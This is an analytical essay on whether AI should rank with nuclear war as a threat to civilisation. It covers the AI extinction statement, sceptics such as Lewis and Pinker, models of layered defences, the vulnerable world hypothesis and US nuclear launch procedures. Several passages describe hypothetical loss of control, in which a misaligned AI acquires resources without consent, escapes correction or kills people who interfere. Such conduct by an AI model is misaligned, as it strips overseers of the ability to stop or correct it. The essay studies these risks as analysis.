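# Whether AI should be ranked with nuclear war, terrorism and political instability as a threat to civilisation

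## The claim and the terms it depends on

Researchers, company executives and governments disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could end human civilisation, and so about whether it ranks with nuclear war among the gravest dangers people face. Some writers instead group AI with terrorism and political upheaval. They argue that all three can do great harm, but that courts, police, elections, markets and rival states detect, limit and repair the damage. On this view, only nuclear weapons could do harm that can't be contained and repaired in this way.

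The best-known expression of the opposing view is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, released in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Its signatories wanted the world to treat the prevention of human extinction by AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders did not sign. Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, also signed, so the comparison with nuclear war had the support of at least one person who had worked on nuclear weapons policy.

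The dispute continued in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to Constantin (2026) in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*.

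James A. Lewis, a technology specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues against alarm about AI in the CSIS paper *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. Lewis argues that nuclear weapons are the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. Other disasters predicted in modern times, he says, have not happened. The New Republic announced an age of famine in 1964, but obesity became widespread instead. Writers in the early 1970s thought four billion people were too many for the planet, which now holds eight billion. Lewis and the psychologist Steven Pinker both fear that exaggerated alarm will produce bad policy.

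The essay offers little argument about AI itself, though. "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not," Lewis writes of those who warn about AI, and spends most of the rest explaining why people believe such things: memories of the Cold War, lost faith in government, and the popularity of horror stories online. All of that could be true and AI could still be dangerous. The failed predictions are some reason for doubt, since they show that clever people often raise false alarms. But a failed forecast of famine doesn't refute a forecast about machines that outthink people, because the two rest on different evidence.

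The philosopher Nir Eisikovits rejects the comparison with pandemics and nuclear weapons in *AI Is an Existential Threat* (2023), an essay that The Conversation published and Scientific American reprinted, because AI is "not in the same league". COVID-19 killed almost 7 million people, the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki probably killed more than 200,000, and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 brought the world to the brink of annihilation. Eisikovits wrote that AI was nowhere near able to do this kind of damage. Existing applications carried out specific tasks, could not plan the chain of goals and sub-goals that a disaster would require, and had no independent access to enough critical infrastructure.

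These claims are about the systems of 2023 and are now dated. By 2025 an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, had placed in the top 5 percent of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, according to a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP. The claims also don't fully address the concern of the Center for AI Safety, which had described it as extinction from "advanced, future AI systems", so someone could accept everything Eisikovits wrote about the AI of 2023 and still sign the statement.

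### The argument in steps

Neither Lewis nor Eisikovits lays the sceptical case out premise by premise, but between them they supply most of the parts:

1. Institutions detect, contain and repair the damage that most shocks do.
2. AI, terrorism and political upheaval produce shocks of that kind.
3. Nuclear war does not, because it can destroy the institutions before they respond.
4. So, of these threats, only nuclear war is existential.

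The reasoning holds together. Whoever rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

The evidence on whether institutions contain most shocks is the record of past disasters, and Lewis's own examples support both answers. American institutions did not prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the financial panic of 2008, but the country survived both. That record is decent on repair but poor on prevention, and repair is possible only after disasters that leave people able to do it.

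This is why nuclear war is listed separately. Lewis points out that a missile takes less than 40 minutes to reach its target, and that a Cold War exchange of thousands of weapons would have killed hundreds of millions of people and destroyed entire economies. The size of today's arsenals and the research on nuclear winter, the global cooling and famine that soot from burning cities might cause, bear on the premise now. But Lewis also credits the dismantling of arsenals with reducing the risk. Institutions do that dismantling, so they do check nuclear war, though they have to act before it starts.

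The claim depends mostly on the premise that groups AI with terrorism and political instability, and that premise can be false for AI but true for the other two. Terrorism and state failure have long histories, with death tolls and recoveries to count, but advanced AI has almost no such record. Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, described human-made dangers of this sort as "threats we have no track record of surviving". Assessing AI therefore relies on less direct evidence about whether AI systems can get round the people and rules meant to restrain them, and how well the restraints that exist in 2026 work.

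Understanding that evidence requires defining three terms. *Advanced AI* covers today's most capable general-purpose systems and the stronger ones that may follow. The most advanced form would be superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) repeats the common example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he could not eat.

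*Malicious use* means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration that a system designed to find medicines could just as easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

Malicious use fits the sceptical argument fairly well. Police can still watch for and arrest a human culprit, and the result looks like terrorism with better, perhaps much better, tools. Misalignment is harder to fit in because it could end in loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape what happens. Institutions could not repair the damage if they had lost the ability to act. This possibility is no longer a fringe concern. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and a summary by the research institute IISD lists possible loss of control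 among the report's risks, under malfunctions.

Sceptics have an answer to this, which Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct as the "checkpoints" argument. Before a superintelligence could kill anyone, people would have to build it, hand it the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy and give it access to weapons, and they could stop at any of these points. They could also switch it off, and Eric Schmidt, formerly the head of Google, once asked whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and do so. Swoboda and colleagues grant that the checkpoints before anyone builds such a system are real. They put little trust in the later ones, since a system that plans and persuades better than any human could probably acquire money and resources without anyone agreeing to hand them over. That reply assumes a very capable system, so Schmidt's question is still a good one if the system is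 weaker.

### Four sizes of disaster

Much of the disagreement arises because the word "existential" has not yet been defined. Swoboda and colleagues found that both critics and proponents used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, although the terms have different meanings.

*Extinction* is the death of every human being, for example through nuclear war or a misaligned AI. The 2023 signatories warned of this, and the Center for AI Safety has since put the word in the title of the statement's page, now *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. American law also uses "existential risk" in this narrow sense. In December 2022, Congress defined it in the U.S. Code as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction.

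*Existential catastrophe* covers extinction and also any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, including permanent loss of control over its future. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) gives the example of an oppressive totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the entire world. Everyone might survive the takeover. The requirement of permanence makes the category hard to apply, because nobody living under such a regime could be certain that it would last. Greaves concedes that under a definition based on how things actually turn out, people could not say in advance which events qualify.

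A *global catastrophe* kills a large share of humanity, often set at 10 percent or more, but leaves recovery possible. The Cold War exchange that Lewis describes is at least a rough example, since about four billion people were alive in the early 1970s and 10 percent of them was 400 million. COVID-19 falls well short, because seven million deaths among eight billion people is less than a tenth of one percent. The definition in American law has no such threshold and requires only significant harm to civilisation at the global scale, so a pandemic like COVID-19 might well qualify.

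*Civilisational collapse* is the breakdown of states, trade and industry across most of the world, even if it is later reversed. The term refers more to failed institutions than to deaths. Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022), in *Climate change and the threat to civilization*, say a society has collapsed when it can no longer maintain security, the rule of law and supplies of necessities such as food and water. They distinguish cases by how far the collapse spreads. Syria during its civil war is a suggested example of local collapse. In what they call the "broken world", many cities and some whole countries have collapsed, and the remaining governments struggle with shortages. In a global collapse, people have all but abandoned every large city and no functioning state exists. This is civilisational collapse in the full sense, and it has never happened. Historians have studied only local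 cases, so any account of how a local collapse would spread worldwide is, as Steel and colleagues admit, somewhat speculative.

"Threat to civilisation" can mean a threat of extinction, collapse or existential catastrophe, and the ranking changes with the meaning. If it means extinction, a nuclear war would have to kill everyone, including people in countries nobody targeted, and the toll Lewis gives falls far short of that. If it means collapse, nuclear war easily qualifies, and political instability is a more serious candidate than it first looked, because collapse consists of the failure of government. If it means existential catastrophe, AI could qualify without killing anyone, because people could lose control of the future and go on living. Terrorism ranks low on all three measures unless terrorists obtain something far worse than bombs, such as an engineered disease, which AI might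 help them do.

Lewis uses "existential" inconsistently. Lewis applies the word to nuclear war because it would kill hundreds of millions of people and wreck economies, which makes it a global catastrophe and perhaps a collapse. But the AI claim that Lewis calls nonsense is that AI threatens the existence of the human race. AI therefore has to meet a stricter definition than nuclear war, which decides the ranking before any evidence is considered.

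### What "alongside" means

Even with the size of the disaster fixed, ranking AI "alongside" nuclear war could be a claim about how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, or how much effort it deserves. The 2023 signatories made only the last claim, about what should be a priority. The Center for AI Safety then headlined its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which sounds like a claim about likelihood, size, or both, and is stronger than the one people signed.

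A confident claim that an AI catastrophe is unlikely is less reassuring than it seems. Bostrom observes that the chance of a mistake in an analysis can be much larger than the risk the analysis reports. Suppose an expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a one in a hundred chance that the expert's reasoning is badly wrong, in which case the true risk is one in ten. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Anyone who is sure that AI will kill everyone should be less confident for the same reason.

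How bad the harm would be depends partly on ethics. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills 100 percent. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing everyone also prevents all future generations from living. Bostrom estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length lie ahead. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

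As Greaves points out, counting future generations as Parfit does comes naturally to those who judge outcomes by adding up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, but it is much less clear what follows for those who care chiefly about effects on particular people. The choice affects the ranking. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 10 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion people and a 1 percent chance that AI kills all eight billion. Multiplying probability by deaths gives 100 million for nuclear war and 80 million for AI, so nuclear war ranks slightly higher. If future generations are counted as well, AI ranks higher by an enormous margin, even though the probabilities are the same.

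How much effort a threat deserves is a further question, because the answer depends on what the effort would achieve and what it would displace. Some critics of the statement object that it distracts from harms AI already causes, and they could do so without disputing any probability estimate. Likewise, someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear war could sign the statement in good conscience if the work seemed to need few resources and hardly anyone was doing it.

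## How institutional checks stop a disaster from spreading

The sceptical argument starts from the premise that institutions detect, contain and repair most damage. Lewis supports it with a few examples from American history. Steven Pinker argues for it at much greater length in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and several essays, so his version is the one to test.

### Why Pinker trusts institutions

Like Lewis, Pinker points to predictions of doom that failed. He argues that mass famine never came because farming improved, democratic government spread, and people who escaped poverty chose to have fewer children. Forecasts of exhausted resources failed because a resource's price rises as it becomes scarce, and people respond, without anyone having to plan it, by conserving the resource, extracting deposits that used to cost too much, or switching to something else.

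The Y2K bug is Pinker's example of a technological scare. Early programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, and in the 1990s experts warned that computers would mistake 2000 for 1900, wiping out bank balances and making planes crash. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, and at midnight almost nothing went wrong. That alone proves little, since a successful precaution and a false alarm look the same afterwards, but Pinker adds that many countries and small businesses had made no repairs and had no trouble either. This is a good argument, though it works only because some places skipped the precaution and everyone else could see what happened to them, which wouldn't be possible with a danger that threatens the whole world at once.

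In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker uses the ideas of Norbert Wiener to explain why societies cope so well. Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of how systems control themselves through feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature and corrects it. Laws, elections, newspapers and professional norms do something similar for a society by alerting people who can fix what is going wrong. Pinker argues that people who predict technological doom ignore or badly underestimate these institutions.

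Taking surveillance as a test case, Pinker concludes that norms and institutions explain almost all the differences in freedom of thought. Western countries have not become less free over the centuries as their technology has improved. Authorities burned heretics when people still wrote with quills, and Britain jailed the philosopher Bertrand Russell for pacifism in the age of radio, whereas the countries with the most advanced technology now score highest on indexes of democracy. China, which has both advanced surveillance technology and one-party rule, fits this pattern poorly. The history also concerns tools that people use on one another, so it doesn't show what would happen if a technology acted on its own or weakened the institutions that restrain it.

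Engineers are part of the feedback too. In *We're told to fear robots* (2018), an excerpt from the book published in Popular Science, Pinker describes AI as a technology like any other, which people develop in small steps, test before use and keep adjusting for safety. He borrows a comparison from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who says that civil engineers have no special name for bridges that stay up because staying up is part of what they mean by a bridge. Pinker argues that stories of ruin by AI contradict themselves because they depend on designers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it.

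Progress is not automatic. In *Enlightenment Wars* (2019), Pinker describes it as the result of solving problems, with each solution creating new problems to solve. Societies make mistakes, see the damage and correct it, as they did with the ozone hole.

Nuclear war is not the only threat that Pinker takes very seriously. Pinker describes both climate change and nuclear war as "real and nowhere near being solved", but thinks people can solve them and notes that the world has cut its nuclear arsenals by 85 percent. In an email of January 2019, which the biologist Jerry Coyne published on the blog Why Evolution Is True, Pinker also named economic stagnation and authoritarian populism. Authoritarian populists attack courts, the press and elections, which provide the feedback that Pinker relies on to deal with the other threats. Pinker expects democratic checks and balances to hold populism back,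 but those checks depend on the same institutions that populists attack.

Pinker thinks false alarms can also cause disasters. Fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped to justify the invasion of 2003. These examples are fair warnings against panic, but in both cases intelligence agencies and legislatures failed to catch a serious error in time, so they give little support to the claim that institutions can be trusted.

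### Torres's criticisms and Pinker's reply

The philosopher Émile P. Torres, who studies threats to human survival, checked the sources behind a few pages of Pinker's chapter on existential threats. In *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment* (2019), Torres reports misused quotations, false statements and attacks on positions that nobody holds.

The most damaging finding is that Pinker's book wrongly lists Stuart Russell among the AI experts who publicly doubt that advanced AI poses an existential threat. Russell is one of the best-known people warning that it does, and he confirmed to Torres that the description was wrong. Pinker also wrote that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. Torres put the number at 45 or more, including one at Pinker's own university. Pinker also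 quotes Eric Zencey on the seductiveness of apocalyptic thinking. Zencey complained to Torres that people use the line to suggest he doubts the danger of ecological collapse, which he does not.

Torres objects most to how Pinker divides people into optimists and pessimists. Many people who worry about extinction hope for an extraordinary future without disease or ageing, and they worry because extinction would prevent it. The statistician Olle Häggström (2019), who had once thought Pinker a trustworthy scholar, called Torres's longer critique of the chapter "crushing".

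Pinker replied in an email to Coyne. He wrote that he had quoted the phrases because they were apt, and that borrowing a phrase doesn't attribute a position to its author. He said Torres had not answered the chapter's arguments about AI and had only appealed to people who disagreed with them. He added that the Russell article also mentions "reasons for optimism" and lists five ways in which people will manage the risk. Pinker thinks people who fear AI often imagine an outlandish machine with no safeguards and then announce that it needs them. He pointed out that even his Cuisinart has a safety guard, and argued that nobody would build a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips.

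Torres is right about Russell. Someone can list ways to manage a danger and still think it grave, as Pinker himself does with nuclear war. Most of the other errors are embarrassing but don't invalidate the argument, and Pinker was entitled to ask for an answer to it.

Food processors have guards because someone worried that people would cut their fingers. In Wiener's view, societies correct themselves when information about a danger reaches people who can act, and warnings are a large part of that information. Pinker can't rely on safeguards and also dismiss the people who call for them. The comparison between AI and bridges raises a harder problem. Engineers learned to build safe bridges partly by studying collapses, which nearly all engineers survived. The comparison holds only if people would survive AI's first serious failure and still be in charge afterwards.

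### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) argues that most harmful events come nowhere near killing everyone because humanity has three layers of defence. This model, from the University of Oxford, helps to distinguish between disasters that people can learn from and those they can't.

*Prevention* keeps disasters from starting. People tend to expand activities that help them and discourage those that harm them, so a very destructive process must need little human help or otherwise get past people's caution. *Response* keeps a disaster from becoming global, because people see the damage and work together to limit it. *Resilience* keeps a global disaster from killing everyone. People live all over the planet, some are out of contact for months at a time or have several years of stored food, and a few survivors might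 be able to rebuild.

Disasters get through prevention, response and resilience in different ways. If terrorists released an engineered virus, prevention would have failed because a small group wanted to do harm. Response could fail because each infection causes more infections, and resilience because people carry the virus wherever they go. In a nuclear war that begins with a false alarm, a handful of people cause enormous destruction at once, and nuclear winter then ruins the harvests that survivors need. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider an AI system that improves unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its aims. Distance and stored food may protect survivors less in this case, since the system could anticipate their plans.

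The model gives a simple formula for the chance that a particular threat causes extinction:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that the disaster starts within some period (such as this century), *g* is the chance that it becomes global if it starts, and *e* is the chance that nobody survives if it becomes global. Their product, *p*, is the chance of extinction from that threat.

The invented numbers below compare a frequent threat, which the later layers usually stop, with a rare one that often defeats them.

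| | Frequent threat | Rare threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it starts this century (*c*) | 90% | 1% |
| Chance that it then becomes global (*g*) | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that nobody then survives (*e*) | 0.1% | 20% |
| Chance of a global disaster (*c* × *g*) | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Chance of extinction (*p*) | about 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The rare threat is 90 times less likely to start but about 110 times more likely to cause extinction. Experience with the frequent threat would build confidence in response and resilience, but none of that confidence should carry over to the rare one. The frequent threat is still more likely to cause a global catastrophe. People who accept every number in the table could therefore disagree about which threat is worse, depending on whether they mainly fear a global catastrophe or extinction.

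Halving any one of the three factors halves *p*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend working on whichever factor is easiest to halve and, if the budget is large enough, on all three. A large asteroid is an exception. It would cause global damage almost at once, so money does more good spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies than on stopping the damage from spreading.

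The calculation changes a great deal when one cause disables several layers at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues did not model such interactions. Their formula remains correct, because *g* and *e* are defined for cases where the earlier layers have already failed. But it is a mistake to estimate *g* and *e* from ordinary disasters, because those left the other defences working.

Suppose the frequent threat has a 1 in 100 chance, each time it starts, of taking a form that also wrecks governments, communications and food supplies. In that form it behaves like the rare threat, with a 50 percent chance of becoming global and then a 20 percent chance of leaving no survivors. The overall chance of extinction rises a hundredfold, from about 1 in 110,000 to about 1 in 1,100. But the average chance that the threat becomes global rises only from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent, so anyone who judged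 the defences by how often they contained the threat would hardly see a difference.

Something like this caused the deadliest accident in aviation history, the collision of two planes on a runway in Tenerife in 1977. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to Tenerife, and the congestion disabled a safeguard there, the use of separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

Defences can also decay without any dramatic event. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) treat existential risk as the product of hazard (the outside danger), vulnerability (the weaknesses of the society it strikes) and exposure (the points where the two meet). They complain that researchers concentrate on the hazards. A society with failing institutions, or whose citizens distrust the authorities, could succumb to a danger it might otherwise have survived. On this account, political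 instability is at least a risk factor, a condition that makes a catastrophe from some other source more likely or worse, even if it could never end civilisation by itself.

*No Place to Hide* examined how well different parts of the world would withstand seven dangers, including nuclear war, pandemics and volcanic eruptions, and found nowhere that could withstand them all. Australia did best, but even it would need trade and international cooperation. The qualities that make a place resilient can also conflict with each other. An isolated island can keep out a virus more easily, but it may struggle to replace machine parts it used to import.

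### What a working check needs

The ways in which these layers fail suggest what a check needs if it is to stop a disaster:

1. Someone notices the danger.
2. There is time to act before the damage is out of control.
3. The people doing the checking are independent of the source of the danger.
4. They have power over that source.
5. Enough people survive to learn from what went wrong.

A danger can keep growing if nobody notices it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention viruses with long incubation periods, which spread far before anyone realises, and asbestos, which builders used widely before they knew it harmed people's health.

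The time needed to stop a disaster depends on how fast people can respond. When trading programs react to one another, share prices can lurch within seconds, which is too fast for a human regulator to step in but perhaps not for an automatic halt to trading. Very slow dangers are also a problem, because people tend to neglect harms to later generations.

Checks need to be independent because people who create a danger often have reasons to hide it. The threat of punishment makes them more careful, but it also encourages cover-ups. A check can also lose its independence by relying on the thing that is about to fail. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, for example, advise against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer.

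Power often depends on cooperation. A health ministry can quarantine its own citizens but can't order another country to do the same. If a disaster cuts communications or destroys trust, many capable people may be unable to act together.

Survival is on the list because institutions can learn from a failure only if most people live through it. They became as good as Pinker describes over a long series of failures, by investigating and trying again.

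Institutions together have to meet all five conditions for a given danger, but no single body has to meet them all. Journalists, for example, notice many problems but can't order anyone to fix them, and courts can give orders but move slowly. For a weak bridge, institutions usually meet every condition. Inspectors who don't work for the builder can find the cracks, officials can close the road, and if the bridge collapses, almost everyone in society survives and can study why. Once a nuclear missile is in flight, there is hardly any time to act, so the checks have to work before the launch.

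### The argument from survival so far

Humanity has survived every danger so far, including, as Pinker points out, nuclear weapons in the hands of Stalin and Mao. This record may suggest that institutional checks work, but it does not prove it.

If institutional checks had failed completely, nobody would be left to record it. If a thousand planets each had a civilisation with a 50 percent chance of destroying itself within a century, about 500 civilisations would remain, and historians on all of those planets could report a perfect record of survival. Historians on planets where the risk was one in a million could report the same. This is an *observer selection effect*. Only survivors can collect the evidence, so it looks the same whether the risk was high or low.

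People often reply with the example of a prisoner who survives a firing squad because every shot misses. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, our survival is some evidence that the risk of extinction is low. Someone who considered a 1 percent and a 50 percent chance of extinction per century equally likely, and then lived through a century, would favour the lower figure by about two to one. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, and even if it is, odds of two to one are not very reassuring.

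Disasters that leave witnesses are more useful to study than those that leave none. If efforts to contain disasters often failed, history should include many that killed a large share of humanity, and the survivors would have recorded them. It includes very few, which is evidence that institutions, or luck, have kept most disasters from spreading.

The evidence is better still for natural dangers, because people have lived with asteroids and volcanoes throughout their existence. Fossils also help because they include species that died out, and a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. A review of the research, *Extinction of the human species*, concludes that extinction from dangers outside human control is extremely unlikely, but finds far greater uncertainty about threats that people create.

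The argument from survival is especially weak for new technology. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) considers the idea that if there were an easy recipe for mass destruction, somebody or something would have found it by now. He replies that chance explores only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange matter, even over billions of years, whereas scientists who understand matter can search in the right place. Nobody found the atomic bomb by chance, for example. The bomb also shows that predictions of safety can fail, as did the predictions of doom that Pinker cites. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior officer in the American armed forces and a former teacher of physics and chemistry, said that it would never go off.

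### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom generalised this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been good for humanity, and some have been mixed. No one has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing acts that almost everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation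 even if they suffered greatly for it.

Bostrom illustrates this with a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The Manhattan Project, which built the first ones, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, but nobody in the 1930s could have known that they would be so hard to build. Suppose, for illustration, that anyone could make a bomb from common materials, and that one person in a million wanted to destroy a city. A world of eight billion people would have 8,000 would-be bombers. Even if an exceptionally good police force stopped 99.9 percent of them, eight cities would be destroyed. Ordinary institutions reduce harm without eliminating it, which societies can tolerate when the crime is fraud or even murder, but not when each failure destroys a city.

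Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The opposite view, which Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that technologies which make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is now. The best point in its favour is that a technology's danger depends on everything around it. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, a fire brigade and building regulations. People can also choose to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones.

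It is hard to see how anyone could establish in time whether the world is vulnerable to a catastrophic invention. A long run of harmless inventions couldn't show that it is safe, because the next one might cause a catastrophe. That catastrophe could reveal the vulnerability, but too late to help.

Bostrom's remedies are much stronger global governance and policing that can stop almost any attack before it happens. At the extreme, everyone would wear a device that let officials watch them constantly. A regime with such equipment would be well placed to hold power for ever. Greaves uses a totalitarian government that does so as an example of an existential catastrophe that kills nobody. Nielsen is reluctant to accept this trade-off and thinks people may be able to design a form of surveillance that suppresses catastrophic risks while protecting liberty at least as well as today's societies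 do, but has not worked out how.

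## Nuclear war, the usual exception

People who trust institutions to contain disasters usually make an exception for nuclear war, mainly because institutions would have so little time to respond. Officials have days or months to limit a financial panic or an epidemic as it spreads, but a large nuclear exchange could kill tens of millions of people, including many of those officials, in an hour.

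The best way to judge whether nuclear war is an exception is to follow a launch decision from the first alarm. The United States has published more than any other nuclear state about how it would make that decision.

### From warning to launch

*All the King's Weapons* (2025), by Mackenzie Knight-Boyle, who studies nuclear forces at the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, describes how an alarm would reach the US president. Satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once, and ground stations would send the data to command centres in Colorado, in Nebraska and at the Pentagon. Radar might confirm the attack about ten minutes after launch. Radar and the satellites' infrared sensors rely on different physics, so the same fault is unlikely to cause a false reading in both.

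This largely meets the first condition for a working check, that someone notices the danger. But the sensors can also give false alarms. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Knight-Boyle that officials can be very confident in a warning but almost never certain. The president may have to decide before the radar data arrive.

A check also needs time to work, and lack of time is the system's greatest weakness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), a missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the American coast might take half that. Officers need some of those minutes to assess the warning and some to carry out an order, so some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options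 and choose. Ronald Reagan put it at six minutes, and wondered how anyone could apply reason to "a blip on a radar scope" in that time.

A military aide follows the president everywhere with the "football", a briefcase that holds communications equipment and a book of prepared attack plans. Jimmy Carter complained that the original plans were too dense to use in a hurry, so planners cut them down to a list that one former aide compared to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can choose a plan from the list, ask for a different one or wait.

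Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, a power known as sole authority. The president needs nobody's agreement, and everyone else in the conversation is there to advise. Neither the generals nor Congress can overrule the order, and no court could hear a case in ten minutes. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation, and perhaps a changed order, more often than to refusal. A working check requires people who are independent of the danger and have power over it, and the advisers have hardly any power, even if they are independent.

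To order a launch, the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit", which proves the caller's identity. The Pentagon can then send an encrypted message of about 150 characters to the launch crews within a minute. Land-based missiles could leave two minutes after the crews receive it, and submarine missiles after about 15. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and only two crews need to turn their keys, so the launch would go ahead even if six of the ten officers refused. This design makes sense as a precaution against an attack that kills some of the crews, but it also means that a few officers with doubts can't stop a mistaken launch, and nobody can recall the missiles afterwards.

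The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. If the president starts the process without any warning of an attack, there is much more time. General Robert Kehler, who used to run US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked what was happening and why they were discussing nuclear weapons. The command centre would probably call in senior officials, whose questions would slow the process. Weaver insists that a president can't start a nuclear war on a whim. That is fairly reassuring, but it relies on officers being willing to question a commander-in-chief who has no legal duty to consult them.

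These arrangements used to be looser. From the 1960s until 1992, the commander of North American air defence had advance permission to use low-yield nuclear weapons against an attack on the United States or Canada, under strict conditions, if repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders failed. Presidents gave such permissions because they feared there would be no time to ask. They gradually withdrew them because, in Kehler's words, "the risks outweighed the benefits". Institutions therefore corrected a nuclear danger in peacetime, without waiting for a catastrophe.

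### Two near misses

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships found the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, the air on board was hot and foul, and the crew could not easily tell a signal from an attack. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, helped calm him, and B-59 surfaced. Other witnesses remember the events differently, and historians still argue about how close Savitsky came to firing.

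By that point most of the checks had failed. The Soviet government could not reach its own submarine, and the people provoking the crew did not know what they were risking. The remaining check was the judgement of a senior officer who happened to be aboard. American submarines had a milder form of the same weakness for decades. Knight-Boyle notes that until 1997 some crews that lost contact with their commanders could physically have launched their missiles without a code from outside.

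On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system mistakenly reported one American missile and then four more. Tensions were already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at an early-warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that the warning was false. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new and unreliable, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later blamed the error on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

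The checks worked better in this case. A separate set of sensors did not confirm the satellites' warning, and a trained person had the authority to say the computer was wrong. Petrov's superiors would also have had to believe the alarm and order a launch, so it is an exaggeration to say he alone saved the world. But he later admitted he had not been sure, and he thought his colleagues, career soldiers without his civilian education, might have passed the warning on as real.

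Some people take these near misses as proof that the checks work, and others as proof that humanity got lucky. The outcomes alone aren't enough to tell who is right. If there were ten incidents this serious during the Cold War, and each had a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of getting through all ten was about 90 percent. At 5 percent each, it was about 60 percent, so survival would be unsurprising in either case. At 20 percent each, it falls to about 11 percent. Survival is therefore evidence against the highest estimates of the risk, but it does little to distinguish a 1 percent risk per incident, which people might tolerate, from a 5 percent risk.

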